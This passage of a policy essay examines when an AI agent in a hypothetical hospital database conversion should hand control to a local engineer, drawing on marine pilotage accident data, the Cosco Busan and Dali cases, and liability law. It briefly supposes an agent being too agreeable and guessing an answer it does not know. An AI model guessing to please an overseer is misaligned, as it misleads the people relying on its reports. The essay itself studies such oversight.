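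On average, g-AMIE took better histories than the clinicians in its trial, and auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than the testers. These results would be a strong argument for fewer handoffs if skill were all that a specialist offered, and the argument will get stronger as models improve.

An agent can be safer than a local expert on average and still need the expert for some jobs. Suppose the hospital's agent causes an accident in 0.02 percent of ordinary conversions, while the engineer causes one in 0.1 percent. One conversion in 1,000 depends on a fact that nobody wrote down, and the agent causes an accident in half of those. Its overall accident rate is then about 0.07 percent, still lower than the engineer's, but roughly 70 percent of its accidents come from those rare conversions. If the handoff zone covered exactly those jobs, the overall rate would fall to about 0.02 percent.

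Trials of the current size would probably miss this, because a random sample of 100 such conversions would have a 90 percent chance of containing none of the rare ones. A real zone would also be less exact and would include many jobs the agent could do better.

A specialist can provide accountability without being more accurate than the AI. A patient who is refused treatment in California can at least find out that the decision was made by a licensed person, who could lose that licence. But a signature protects nobody if the person signing hasn't read the file. The clinicians in Boston were better placed than the overseers of g-AMIE because they examined the patient themselves and could reach their own view without reading the transcript.

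Independence is the least studied of the four. In Utah's prescription programme, for instance, the first reviewers were the company's own physicians. To measure how much an AI system's proposal sways specialists, researchers would need some of them to commit to an answer before seeing the proposal.

The hospital could test whether local knowledge and independence matter in the same experiment. It could copy its database and plant faults that depend on undocumented facts about its wards. Its own engineer and an equally skilled one from another hospital would each direct some conversions from the start and only review the agent's finished plan in others. If the local engineer caught no more faults than the outsider, the health authority would have little reason to insist on a local one. If both caught far fewer faults when they only reviewed the agent's plan, the authority should require the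 engineer to direct the work.

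## What the accident record of piloted ships shows

Few trials have tested what a specialist adds to an AI system, and most are small. Pilotage has a much longer record of failures, kept by insurers, accident investigators and courts. That record is good evidence of how a handoff to an expert goes wrong, but much weaker evidence of how often the expert prevents an accident.

### Twenty years of insurance claims

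The largest count comes from the International Group of P&I Clubs, the shipowners' liability insurers. Over the 20 insurance years from February 1999 to February 2019, the insurers recorded 1,046 incidents in which they judged that a pilot's error had caused or contributed to a claim of more than $100,000. The total cost was $1.82 billion, an average of $1.74 million per incident.

| Type of incident | Number | Share of incidents | Total cost | Average cost |
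|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a dock, crane, bridge or other object | 630 | 60% | $1,149 million | $1.82 million |
| Collision with another ship | 327 | 31% | $480 million | $1.47 million |
| Grounding | 81 | 8% | $191 million | $2.35 million |
| Damage without contact, mostly from a ship's wash | 8 | 1% | $3 million | $0.34 million |

Contacts are the most common type because most pilots are aboard to bring a ship to a berth or take it away from one.

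A few very large claims account for much of the cost. One contact in the 2007 insurance year cost more than $200 million, at least 11 percent of the 20-year total. Three groundings cost slightly more than the other 78 put together. In the insurers' incomplete figures for 2019, three accidents in which container ships hit dockside cranes made up over 80 percent of the year's cost.

The average is therefore a poor guide to a typical claim, and a few quiet years are weak evidence about the risk. A health authority would have the same difficulty judging its handoff rule. Five years without a serious dosing accident would not prove that the rule worked, or that the hospital could do without it.

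The insurers acknowledge several weaknesses in their data. Each insurer chose which claims to include, often subjectively, and may have missed some. They updated their figures at different times. Fewer of them reported claims in 2017 and 2018, which may explain part of the fall from 79 incidents in 2014 to 34 in 2018. The threshold stayed at $100,000 for 20 years, so inflation alone would have pushed more incidents over it.

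Most of the records contain no account of what happened. When a ship damages a dock, the shipowner is generally liable whoever was at fault, so the insurer's staff concentrate on limiting the cost rather than investigating the accident. The ship's flag state often doesn't investigate either. The insurers nonetheless conclude that the usual cause is "a collective under-performance of the bridge team", meaning the ship's officers as well as the pilot. They handle these claims for a living and may well be right, but their database can't confirm it. Gard's *Pilot on the bridge* (2021) repeats the conclusion, but Gard is a member of the insurers' group and relies on the same study.

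This weakness could easily recur with AI agents. If an insurer paid for each dosing accident without asking why it happened, the hospital would know what its accidents cost but not how to prevent more of them. The health authority should require an investigation even when nobody disputes the payment.

### About one large claim in 60,000 boardings

Preston quotes a figure of one boarding every ten seconds, or about 3.15 million a year. At that rate, the insurers' average of 52 incidents a year is about one for every 60,000 boardings, and the claims cost about $29 per boarding.

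The insurers estimated the traffic differently. They started with 1.89 million port arrivals in 2018, leaving out passenger ships, and removed a tenth to allow for exemption certificates. They then doubled the result to include departures, which gave about 3.4 million piloted movements a year. At 52 incidents a year, that is one in 65,000. Using only the 34 incidents recorded for 2018 would give one in 100,000, but 2018 is one of the years with incomplete reporting. (The study's text puts the number for that year at 30, which doesn't match its own table.)

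The true accident rate of piloted ships must be higher than one in 60,000, because the count leaves out:

- claims of $100,000 or less
- ships whose owners buy liability insurance outside the group
- damage to the ship itself, which owners usually insure separately
- accidents that the insurers didn't attribute to the pilot
- near misses.

Incidents and near misses are far more common than large claims. In the International Chamber of Shipping's 2016 survey, which the insurers reprint, crews reported an incident or near miss with a pilot aboard in 30 of about 840 responses, or about one port call in 28. Even if every call involved two boardings, there would be roughly a thousand such events for each large claim. The real ratio could be lower, because crews with a bad experience may have been more likely to respond.

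### Why counting accidents can't show whether pilots help

IBJ's *The Swedish Club shares knowledge* (2019) reports that, in a marine insurer's recent claims, a pilot was aboard in 30 percent of the collisions, 66 percent of the contacts and 58 percent of the groundings. Pilots are aboard in shallow channels and beside docks, where ships are most likely to run aground or hit something, so these figures don't by themselves show that pilots make groundings more likely.

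Such percentages can be misleading. Suppose a fleet has one accident on the open sea and four in harbour, where it carries pilots. Without pilots, it would have had ten accidents in harbour. Pilots were aboard in four of the fleet's five accidents, or 80 percent, even though they prevented six others.

The insurers' figures help to estimate the accident risk once the expert takes over, which is pH + t in the basic handover rule. They contain no information about pA, the risk if the expert never takes over, because a ship that must take a pilot almost never makes the same passage without one.

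None of these sources shows what share of accidents pilots prevent. The insurers' study includes no unpiloted ships, and the Norwegian and US comparisons between groups of navigators lack reliable accident rates. Measuring that share directly would require comparing similar ships in the same waters, some with pilots and some without.

Another approach is to compare accidents in the same waters before and after a state makes pilotage compulsory, but other things change over that time too. Pilotage became compulsory on the Great Barrier Reef in 1991, just before satellite navigation and electronic charts spread through the merchant fleet. A fall in accidents over the following decade could have come from any of the three.

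A better comparison would be between the accident rates of cargo ships just above and just below the Reef's 70-metre limit for compulsory pilotage. These ships are much alike, except that only the longer ones must take a pilot. If the rates differed sharply, pilotage would be the most likely explanation.

Accidents are rare, which makes the effect of pilots hard to measure. Suppose pilots halve the probability of a serious accident from one in 10,000 passages to one in 20,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a study would need about 470,000 passages on each side of the limit. If it counted near misses instead, and pilots halved those from 3 percent of passages to 1.5 percent, it would need only about 1,500 on each side. Near misses would be a useful substitute only if they had much the same causes as accidents, which researchers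 would have to check.

A health authority could run a cleaner test than a port can. Among low-risk jobs near the edge of the handoff zone, such as changes to adult wards that the engineer can reverse before the next drug round, it could choose at random which ones the engineer must take over. If it then checked every completed job for wrong doses before any nurse opened a cabinet, it could estimate both pA and pH. Random selection would be much harder to justify for the children's ward, where the authority should use a duplicate database instead.

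### Cooperation between pilot and crew

Respondents to the Chamber's survey also rated the pilot's briefing, cooperation and communication. The insurers' reprint presents those ratings alongside the reports of incidents and near misses.

| What the crew rated | Calls with an incident or near miss, where the rating was poor | Calls with an incident or near miss, where the rating was good |
|---|---|---|
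| Briefing | 7 of 30 (23%) | 23 of 810 (2.8%) |
| Cooperation with the bridge team | 9 of 27 (33%) | 20 of 812 (2.5%) |
| Communication | 8 of 39 (21%) | 22 of 804 (2.7%) |

The incident rate in these figures was about 13 times higher where cooperation was poor, yet the Chamber saw "no apparent causal relationship". It may have concluded this because most of the incidents happened on calls with good ratings. But nearly all calls had good ratings, so the rates matter more than the totals. The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

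The gap could still be misleading, because crews rated cooperation after the event, and a master whose ship has just scraped a quay will probably rate the pilot's cooperation lower. Even if poor cooperation caused the whole difference, good cooperation on every call would have prevented only about 8 of the 29 incidents.

Canadian investigators had studied the same relationship two decades earlier. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine investigation report SM9501* opens with the grounding of the *Concert Express* in Halifax Harbour in June 1992. The ship was manoeuvring around an anchored ship in dense fog, under the conduct of a pilot.

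The investigators then analysed 273 occurrences involving piloted ships in Canadian waters. Most involved misunderstandings, inattention or a lack of communication, according to the summary in *TSB Recommendation M95-10*. This is better evidence than the insurers' because investigators looked for causes, but it also lacks a comparison group. Misunderstandings presumably also occur on many passages that end safely, and the study's main finding doesn't show how many.

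The Transportation Safety Board of Canada recommended in October 1995 that navigation officers show skill in bridge resource management before they receive a certificate of continued proficiency. Bridge resource management means making good use of all the people, equipment and information on the bridge. In March 2026, the Board still rated the response to this recommendation as unsatisfactory. It gave the same rating to the response to a companion recommendation, *TSB Recommendation M95-09*.

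A health authority that wants engineers and agents to rehearse together should therefore make rehearsal a condition of the engineer's licence from the start. If it waits for an accident and then merely recommends rehearsals, hospitals may put them off for years.

### The Cosco Busan

On the morning of 7 November 2007, the container ship *Cosco Busan* left Oakland, California, in fog so thick that people in the wheelhouse couldn't always see the bow. The pilot had 26 years of experience in San Francisco Bay, and the master was visiting the area for the first time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, had an unusually full record of the accident because the ship's data recorder stored conversations and radar images. Its report is *Allision of Hong Kong-Registered Containership M/V Cosco Busan with the Delta Tower* (2009); an allision is a collision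 with a fixed object.

Local guidance advised ships to stay in their berths if visibility was below half a nautical mile. That morning it was a quarter of a mile or less, and the pilots of six other large ships decided to wait, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prison Sentence for Cosco Busan pilot*. Accident counts leave out decisions like these, which are part of what local experts contribute when they do their job well.

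The ship's checklist recorded that the master and pilot had discussed the passage, but the data recorder captured no such discussion. The pilot said the master received a card and could have asked questions. The master asked none, discouraged by what seemed a "cold face". The master also assumed the authorities would have closed the port if it had been unsafe to leave.

About eight minutes before the accident, the pilot asked what two red triangles on the electronic chart meant. The master replied that they were "on bridge". Later the pilot asked whether a point on the chart was the centre of the bridge, and the master said yes. But the triangles marked buoys on either side of a bridge tower, and the pilot was steering towards them. The master later testified to having guessed, without realising the question was serious.

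A Coast Guard traffic centre was following the ship on its screens. Three minutes before the accident, an operator noticed that the ship was off course and asked the pilot's intentions. The operator quoted the ship's direction of travel but called it the heading, which is the direction the bow points, and this confused the pilot. The operator then asked whether the pilot still meant to pass through the same span, accepted the answer and did not call again.

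The ship hit the fender around the tower at 8:30. Nobody was hurt, but about 53,500 gallons of fuel oil leaked into the bay, fouling 26 miles of shoreline and killing more than 2,500 birds. The clean-up cost over $70 million. The insurers don't name the ship behind their claim of more than $200 million, but the year and type of accident match this one.

The NTSB concluded that the pilot was most likely taking several prescription drugs that impair thinking. The pilot hadn't reported all of them to the Coast Guard or the state's pilot commission. But the Coast Guard knew enough to look more closely, and the NTSB found that the agency should not have let the pilot keep working. A doctor had also declared the pilot fit, despite knowing about several of the pilot's drugs and medical conditions.

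The impairment would have been hard to notice because the pilot could still give competent rudder orders. Those orders were right for reaching the red triangles, but the pilot had trouble interpreting the radar and the chart. The NTSB thought the pilot would probably have completed the passage safely in clear weather.

This is a problem for any rule that lets an agent pause when an engineer seems incapacitated. An impaired engineer might give clear, orderly instructions for converting the wrong ward, and the agent could catch the mistake only by comparing them with the agreed plan. The *Cosco Busan*'s master couldn't make that comparison, because the pilot had never explained the plan.

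The pilot's question about the triangles was a warning sign, because an expert on the bay was asking a newcomer to explain a chart of it. The NTSB found that the question should have prompted the master to follow the ship's progress more closely. It concluded that he was reluctant to speak up because of cultural differences and the pilot's greater local experience.

Software doesn't share those reasons for deferring to a pilot, but its training may make it too agreeable. Suppose the hospital's engineer asks, "This is the adult ward, right?" and the agent knows only the ward number. Guessing "yes" would be as dangerous as the master's guess. The agent should answer that its records don't show the type of ward, then pause until the engineer has checked. If the engineer asks about something they ought to know, the agent has good reason to call the second engineer.

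The NTSB named three probable causes: the pilot's impairment, the lack of a proper briefing and communication, and the master's poor oversight. It also blamed the company that managed the ship for inadequate training, and the Coast Guard for its medical checks.

Deborah Hersman, a member of the board, voted against the report. She thought the master's failure was only a contributing cause, because the compulsory pilot had steered the ship into the bridge. She pointed out that the board had blamed the pilot for several earlier accidents without mentioning the master. The board hadn't explained why it was changing its approach.

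Hersman also wanted the board to name the traffic centre as a contributing cause. The centre's supervisor had told an investigator that staff watching the screens "predicted that they would hit the bridge". The majority agreed that the centre should have given a clear warning, but couldn't determine whether one would have prevented the accident.

The majority's doubt is reasonable, since a loaded ship needs time and room to turn, but Hersman's objection is more useful for designing oversight. A watcher who sees an accident coming and only asks a polite question adds little protection. International guidance already gave traffic centres a plainer phrase, "You are running into danger".

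The traffic centre had also called the pilot by a personal code name instead of the ship's name. The master said this made it hard to tell at first that the call was about the ship. The NTSB recommended that traffic centres identify the ship in their calls, and that the Coast Guard make clear when the centres' staff should direct a ship.

The hospital should do the same for the second person who watches the database. That person needs a standard warning, the right to stop the work between wards, and a channel that reaches the engineer and the agent together. The hospital has an advantage over the traffic centre because it can usually stop a conversion much faster than a crew can stop a ship.

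The pilot pleaded guilty to negligently causing the spill and to killing protected birds, and received ten months in prison. The sentence angered many pilots, according to Professional Mariner's *Bar Pilot in San Francisco Bay oil spill is sentanced*, but it survived an appeal.

The managing company, Fleet Management, had to pay $10 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Shipping Firm Sentenced to Pay $10 Million for Causing Cosco Busan* describes how supervisors ashore ordered the crew to create a false passage plan after the accident. An officer also added positions to the ship's chart that nobody had recorded during the voyage.

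The forgeries show why the maintenance company, and not just its agent, must be unable to alter the hospital's log. After an accident, both the company and the engineer may have reasons to falsify it. On the *Cosco Busan*, the data recorder contradicted the checklist and cast doubt on the pilot's account. The pilot said that he had discussed the triangles with the master before departure and that the radar had been faulty. The recorder captured no such conversation, and its radar images looked normal.

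### The Dali

In the early hours of 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* was leaving Baltimore under pilotage when it lost electrical power. The NTSB's *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts* (2025) traces the failure to a label wrapped around a single signal wire, which kept the wire from going fully into its socket. The poor connection caused a circuit breaker to open, and the ship suffered two blackouts, losing propulsion and steering.

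The ship began to swing towards a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The pilots and crew tried to change its path, but the ship had no propulsion and was too close to the bridge for their efforts to work. Much of the bridge collapsed. Seven road workers and an inspector were on the bridge, and six of the workers died.

The pilots' one decisive contribution was raising the alarm. Dispatchers and the Maryland Transportation Authority then stopped traffic from driving onto the bridge, and the NTSB found that these quick actions prevented greater loss of life.

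The insurers' method would exclude the *Dali* because it counts only accidents to which a pilot's error contributed. A count of all accidents with a pilot aboard would include it and make pilotage look worse. Neither count would credit the pilots with helping to keep drivers off the bridge. An expert can also limit the harm from accidents that the expert couldn't have prevented, and the basic rule leaves out this reduction in L.

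Pilots are helpless when a ship loses power partly because the ship keeps drifting. A database doesn't drift when the agent stops, but nurses go on opening cabinets. If the agent failed halfway through a ward, the engineer's most urgent job might be to stop people using that ward's cabinet, before trying to repair the data. The engineer therefore needs a way to lock the cabinets without going through the agent.

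The bridge's owner had also failed to keep up with a growing hazard. In 1980, a 390-foot container ship lost propulsion and hit the same bridge, doing only minor damage. The *Dali* was ten times that ship's size. According to the NTSB, the Maryland authority was probably unaware of the risk of a strike by such a ship, even though guidance had long recommended that bridge owners assess it. Handoff rules for AI agents can become outdated in the same way. A rule written for an agent that maintains one hospital's servers needs to be reassessed when the company starts running copies of that agent in forty hospitals.

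Stopping the traffic did not save the people already on the bridge. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) lists among its safety issues the lack of an effective way to warn motorists and tell highway workers to evacuate. Ward staff would need a similar warning if a conversion failed during a drug round. The engineer should be able to reach every ward with one call, and the hospital should test that call at night, when a nurse may be taking a dose from a cabinet.

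## Who pays when the expert makes the mistake

Cleaning up the *Cosco Busan* oil spill cost more than $70 million, far more than any pilot could pay. Courts and legislatures have argued for two centuries about who should pay for a compulsory pilot's mistakes. Most have decided that the shipowner should, even though the owner didn't choose the pilot and couldn't legally sail without one. An operator whose agent must hand over control to a local expert is in much the same position.

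### A claim against the ship

In July 1863, the British steamship *China* left New York for Liverpool with a compulsory pilot aboard and sank the brig *Kentucky* just outside Sandy Hook. The crew had obeyed the pilot's orders, and nobody disputed that the pilot was entirely to blame. New York required foreign ships to take the first licensed pilot who offered or pay the fee anyway. The owners argued that nothing could be more unjust than holding people responsible for something the law had made them do.

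In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court agreed that the law had compelled the ship to take the pilot, but still made the ship pay. Its reasoning depends on the claim being in rem (Latin for "against the thing"), which means that the victim sues the ship itself. In an ordinary lawsuit, the claimant must show that the person being sued did wrong or is legally responsible for someone who did. In a claim in rem, it doesn't matter who chose the pilot, because the collision itself gives the victim a maritime lien, which is a right to payment out of the ship's value. The lien stays with the ship even if the owner sells it.

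The court also appealed to fairness. The pilot serves the ship as much as the crew do, and the owner pays both. The ship had come to New York voluntarily, and its owners were bound to know the port's rules. Less convincingly, the court argued that a master could remove a pilot as freely as any junior officer. According to Quick's later account, a master needs much better grounds to remove a pilot.

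The practical reason was that pilots have little money. If victims could sue only the pilot, their remedy would often be a "mere delusion", and the worse the accident, the smaller the share of the loss the pilot could cover.

Thirty years later, another claim failed because the damage was on land. In 1892, the French liner *La Bretagne* hit a New York pier while leaving under a compulsory pilot, causing more than $13,000 of damage. The pier's owner sued the shipping line. In *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901), the US Supreme Court held that the line owed nothing.

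Maritime law did not then cover damage on land, so the pier's owner had to rely on common law, the general law made by judges. Common law makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes because employers choose their employees and give them orders. The shipping line had neither chosen the pilot nor given him orders. The US Supreme Court did not overrule *The China*, because a lien on a ship doesn't depend on whether the owner is personally liable. The same mistake could therefore give the owner of a sunken brig a good claim and the owner of a broken pier almost none. Congress ended this difference in 1948 by extending maritime law to damage that ships cause ashore.

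Unlike a ship, the maintenance agent in the hospital example is not worth seizing to satisfy a claim. A copy of it has almost no resale value, and the company can make another in minutes. If the company has no other assets, a patient's claim could be as worthless as a claim against a pilot. A health authority could address this by requiring every operator to carry insurance before its agent accesses a hospital's systems.

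### How owners lost their defence

English law favoured shipowners for most of the nineteenth century. The *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894* excused owners and masters from paying anyone for damage caused by a compulsory pilot's fault or incapacity. Judges disliked this rule, and one called it "fruitful of injustice", as the US Supreme Court noted. The courts narrowed it by requiring owners to prove that the pilot was at fault and that the crew had not contributed at all. According to *'The Plot of the Pilot'*, Woonings's study of Australian pilotage law, owners then brought a great many cases trying to blame the pilot alone.

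The 1910 Brussels Convention on collisions ended the defence of compulsory pilotage. The convention, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *International Conventions for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1913), holds a ship liable for its pilot's fault "even when the pilot is carried by compulsion of law". The Australian minister Sir William Lyne had objected to the draft at a shipping conference in 1907. He argued in *Memorandum by Sir W. Lyne on the Brussels Draft Conventions on Collisions* that if the law forces a master to take a pilot, the owner should not have to pay for damage the pilot does to another ship. Lyne was right that the owner had done nothing wrong, but neither had the owner of the other ship, and somebody had to bear the loss.

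The convention covered only collisions between vessels. Britain's *Pilotage Act, 1913* went further and made owners liable for any damage their ships caused under compulsory pilotage, so the owner of a damaged pier could also claim. Shipowners had until 1918 to prepare. The *Pilotage Act 1987* keeps the same rule.

### Whether the pilot's employer should share the cost

A pilot's employer usually has more money than the pilot, so shipowners have tried to recover from employers. The leading Australian case began when the *Oceanic Crest* damaged a structure protecting a wharf at Dampier, in Western Australia. The ship's pilot, who had been negligent, worked for Pilbara Harbour Services, a private company with the sole right to supply pilots there. The shipowner had to pay the wharf's owner and asked Pilbara to contribute.

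In 1986 the High Court of Australia refused, by three votes to two, to hold Pilbara liable for the pilot's mistake. According to the summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, the majority reasoned that Pilbara could tell the pilot which ship to board but not how to steer it, because the pilot was carrying out a duty imposed by law. Pilbara had met its own duty by sending a qualified pilot. The majority also thought that the law had in effect made the shipowner the pilot's employer, and that the pilot couldn't have two employers.

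Both dissenting judges would have made Pilbara contribute. Justice Deane pointed out that many employers depend on experts whose work they can't direct and still pay for those experts' mistakes. Deane also worried about victims without insurance, who would have nobody else worth suing if a foreign shipowner were out of reach or able to limit what it pays.

Malcolm (1993), in *The Negligent Pilot and the Himalaya Clause*, calls the decision a lost opportunity to bring pilotage law into the twentieth century. Malcolm had been the shipowner's lawyer and admits that any criticism might seem biased. But the dissents are more convincing when a company sells pilotage for profit, since it can decide how long its pilots work and how often they train.

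Other countries have also protected the pilot's employer. In 1993, an English court held that the Port of London Authority was not liable when the *Cavendish* struck a fixed mark in the Thames, because the authority had to supply an authorised pilot but did not pilot the ship (CML CMI Database). South Africa's 2005 ports law protects both the ports authority and the pilot if the pilot acted in good faith. It treats the pilot as the shipowner's servant, as Woggon (2009) explains in *Liability for Compulsory Pilots*.

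The hospital in the example is in Pilbara's position. It employs the engineer and can't overrule the engineer's judgement about the cabinets, but it decides whether the engineer starts a conversion rested or at the end of a 14-hour shift. If a court followed the majority in *Oceanic Crest*, the hospital would save money on staffing and bear none of the cost of the resulting mistakes.

### What pilots themselves can owe

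Many countries also limit what a negligent pilot has to pay. The table draws on the *Pilotage Act 1987*, Ireland's *Harbours Act, 1996*, Woonings's account of Australian state laws in 2010, Woggon's account of South Africa, and the Italian rule described by the International Group of P&I Clubs.

| Place | The most a negligent pilot owes |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £1,000 plus the pilotage charge for the voyage |
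| Ireland | A bond of up to £100 plus the pilotage charge |
| Victoria and Western Australia | A$200 plus the pilotage charge |
| Queensland | Nothing |
| South Africa | Nothing, if the pilot acted in good faith |
| Italy | €1 million, with compulsory insurance |

If a British harbour authority employs its pilots, its liability is also capped, at £1,000 for each authorised pilot on its staff. A port with 40 pilots would owe at most £40,000 for an accident, unless the authority itself caused the loss deliberately or recklessly. Even £40,000 is a small fraction of the average large claim in the insurers' study.

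The British limit protects only authorised pilots. *Legal opinion piloting oversize vessels*, published in the pilots' magazine Pilotmag, argues that a pilot who takes a ship larger than their licence allows loses this protection and could owe the full amount. If that is right, the limit gives pilots a strong reason to refuse work they aren't qualified to do. A rule for AI agents could likewise protect the hospital's engineer only for systems on which they have passed the test of local knowledge.

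### The Panama Canal's exception

The Panama Canal's operator had more control over ships and also more liability for damage to them. When the United States ran the canal, the law required the operator to pay for damage that its employees' negligence caused to ships in the locks, according to govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. OpenJurist's *Part 4* shows that the operator could generally pay no more than $50,000 if no canal pilot had control of the ship.

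Outside the locks, a ship required to carry a canal pilot could claim for damage suffered under way only if the pilot had control at the time. Under *22 USC 3772* (OpenJurist), the canal operator also reduced the payment in proportion to any fault by the ship or its crew, so a master who hid a steering problem from the pilot would recover less.

Under these rules, the party in control of the ship paid for the accident. The canal's operator was unusually well placed to accept this because it employed the pilots, ran the locks and collected a toll from every ship, so it could both prevent accidents and spread their cost. A health authority that requires a handoff but doesn't employ the engineer has much less influence over what happens in the session.

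### Why insurance is cheaper on the ship's side

Quick describes pilots as the "shallow pockets" in the relationship. He also argues that if pilots had to insure themselves against large claims, they would add the premiums to their fees, which the shipowner already pays. Quick doubts that the ship's own insurer would cut its premium by the same amount, so the owner would end up paying twice to cover one risk. Pilotage fees are also small compared with a ship's revenue, so a cost that is minor for the shipowner could greatly increase the fee.

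Judging by the insurers' figures, this effect might be modest on average. Large claims involving pilot error came to about $29 per boarding, which would not ruin a pilotage service. But a small association of pilots couldn't buy insurance at that price, because one accident in the study cost over $200 million. Its insurer would charge extra for the risk of such a claim, while the shipowners' insurers can spread the cost across most of the world's fleet.

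The International Group of P&I Clubs calls a worldwide shift of liability to pilots unrealistic. It expects that every piloted ship would bear the cost and that insurers would recover little. This is good evidence for Quick's view because the Group would save the most money if pilots paid more.

The same reasoning favours making the maintenance company pay. It can insure one agent across forty hospitals, while each hospital's engineer would have to buy a separate policy against a $10 million claim for a job they do a few times a year.

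### Whether pilots and ports still have reason to take care

A port that owes at most £40,000 has little financial reason to buy a better simulator, even if it would prevent a multimillion-dollar accident. The usual reply is that pilots have other things to lose, including their licences, which authorities can suspend or withdraw. Such discipline dates back to at least 1541, when an English admiralty judge quoted by Woggon barred two pilots from the trade as "lazy, negligent and careless men".

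Under the *Pilotage Act 1987*, a pilot can also be imprisoned for up to two years for causing or risking serious damage to a ship, or death or serious injury to someone aboard, if the act was deliberate, a neglect of duty, or committed under the influence of drink or drugs. Youde argues in *Criminality in the law of marine pilotage* that a harbour authority would also commit a crime if it supplied an unqualified pilot when a qualified one was available, but no court has yet tested this argument.

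Both kinds of discipline have gaps. The British offence covers danger to the piloted ship and the people on it, but not to a wharf or another vessel, so a pilot who destroyed a jetty without endangering the ship or anyone aboard might not commit it. A licensing authority can act only if it finds out what went wrong, and insurers seldom investigate when the shipowner has to pay anyway. Making the shipowner pay therefore weakens the licensing system that is supposed to keep pilots careful, unless somebody else has a duty to investigate.

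### Liability rules for self-driving cars and AI

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts criminal responsibility as control passes between car and driver. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driving seat commits no offence through the way it drives. A company approved by the government is accountable to regulators for the car's driving. After the car signals the person to take over, they keep their immunity until they take control or a set period ends, after which they are responsible for the driving. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

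The set period matters because without it, a company could escape blame by designing its car to hand over control just before a crash. An AI agent's operator might be tempted to do the same. If liability passed to the hospital's engineer as soon as the session opened, the maintenance company would gain by having its agent call the engineer after a conversion had started to go wrong.

Compensation for injured people works differently. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to find out whether the software or the sensors failed. British law on cars is therefore similar to its law on pilotage, in that a party the victim can identify must pay compensation, while whoever was in control can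 be punished.

The European Union has made the manufacturer of a defective product the main payer. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. The company can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that someone else's mistake contributed to the harm.

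This would help the hospital's patients if the agent were defective, perhaps because it gave the engineer a misleading briefing, but not if the agent worked perfectly and the engineer gave a bad order. The *China* was held liable even though nothing was wrong with the ship or its crew, so maritime law protects victims of an expert's mistake better than the directive does. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have given victims of AI another route by making it easier to sue over negligence.

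Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that another person was at fault, so the maintenance company could try to blame the engineer. A mandatory handoff rule would need its own version of the 1910 convention's Article 5, making the operator liable to victims even if the local expert made the mistake.

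### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can absorb blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human, who may have had little control. Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the confusing systems they had to use.

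A marine pilot usually has real control of the ship's movement, and the shipowner pays most of the damages. But the pilot can still go to prison, as happened in the *Cosco Busan* case. Others shared the blame for that accident, but the pilot had chosen to sail in thick fog, so he was not blamed for something he had little control over.

The hospital's engineer could be much closer to Elish's description, depending on how the hospital divides the work. It is fair to hold the engineer responsible for a careless order if they direct the conversion and have enough time and their own view of the database. But an engineer approving the agent's fortieth plan at 3 a.m. is only signing off on a decision the agent mostly made. If the maintenance company could avoid paying by pointing to that signature, it would have a reason to prefer rushed approvals, which would cost little and give it someone to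 blame.

### A $10 million mistake under four rules

Suppose the engineer is properly in charge of the conversion and knows about the microgram cabinets on the children's ward. Last month the hospital moved two of those cabinets to an adult ward, but the engineer forgets this. The agent carries out the engineer's order correctly. Patients on the adult ward get the wrong doses, and the losses come to $10 million.

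The engineer has $200,000 that a court could take. The maintenance company is insured for the whole loss. Three precautions, with invented costs, could have made the accident less likely:

- The engineer could have spent an extra hour checking the cabinets, at a personal cost of $200. This would have cut the probability of an accident by 0.05 percentage points, which is worth $5,000 in expected losses.
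- The company could have spent $500 on a better briefing, cutting the probability by 0.02 points, worth $2,000.
- The health authority could have spent $300 on retesting the engineer's local knowledge, cutting it by 0.01 points, worth $1,000.

All three precautions are worthwhile for society as a whole. The table shows how much each party would reduce its own expected payments by taking its precaution.

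| Who is liable | Patients recover | Engineer saves, for $200 | Company saves, for $500 | Authority saves, for $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer alone | $200,000 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| The operator pays all | $10 million | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |
| The engineer pays up to $10,000 and the operator the rest | $10 million | $5 | $1,998 | $0 |
| The authority that imposed the handoff | $10 million | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

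**If the engineer alone is liable**, patients recover 2 percent of their loss. The engineer also has too little financial reason to make the extra check, because someone with $200,000 can't lose $10 million. Fear of ruin might still make the engineer more careful, but it might also make every engineer refuse the job. The company would gain by handing as much work as possible to the engineer, including work that its agent could do more safely.

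**If the operator pays all**, patients recover everything and the company improves its briefing. The engineer saves nothing by making the check, but the check would spare the company $5,000 in expected losses, so the company would gladly pay the hospital $200 for the extra hour. The rule that stops the company from choosing or hurrying the engineer should still let it pay for more of the engineer's time.

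Insurance could give the company less reason to be careful. If the insurer charged every operator the same premium, a better briefing would save the company very little. To prevent this, the insurer would have to charge less for agents with good records or make the company pay a substantial part of each claim.

The results are almost the same if the engineer's share has a limit. With a $10,000 limit, the extra check is worth only $5 to the engineer, so the liability is mainly symbolic, but it still exposes the engineer to a personal lawsuit. A limit is useful if the law would otherwise make the engineer liable for more.

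**If the health authority pays**, patients recover their full losses and the authority has a reason to test engineers properly, but the company loses its financial reason to brief the engineers well. The authority would also pay for accidents during handoffs but not for those it could have prevented by requiring a handoff. It could therefore save money by shrinking the handoff zone, even if more patients came to harm.

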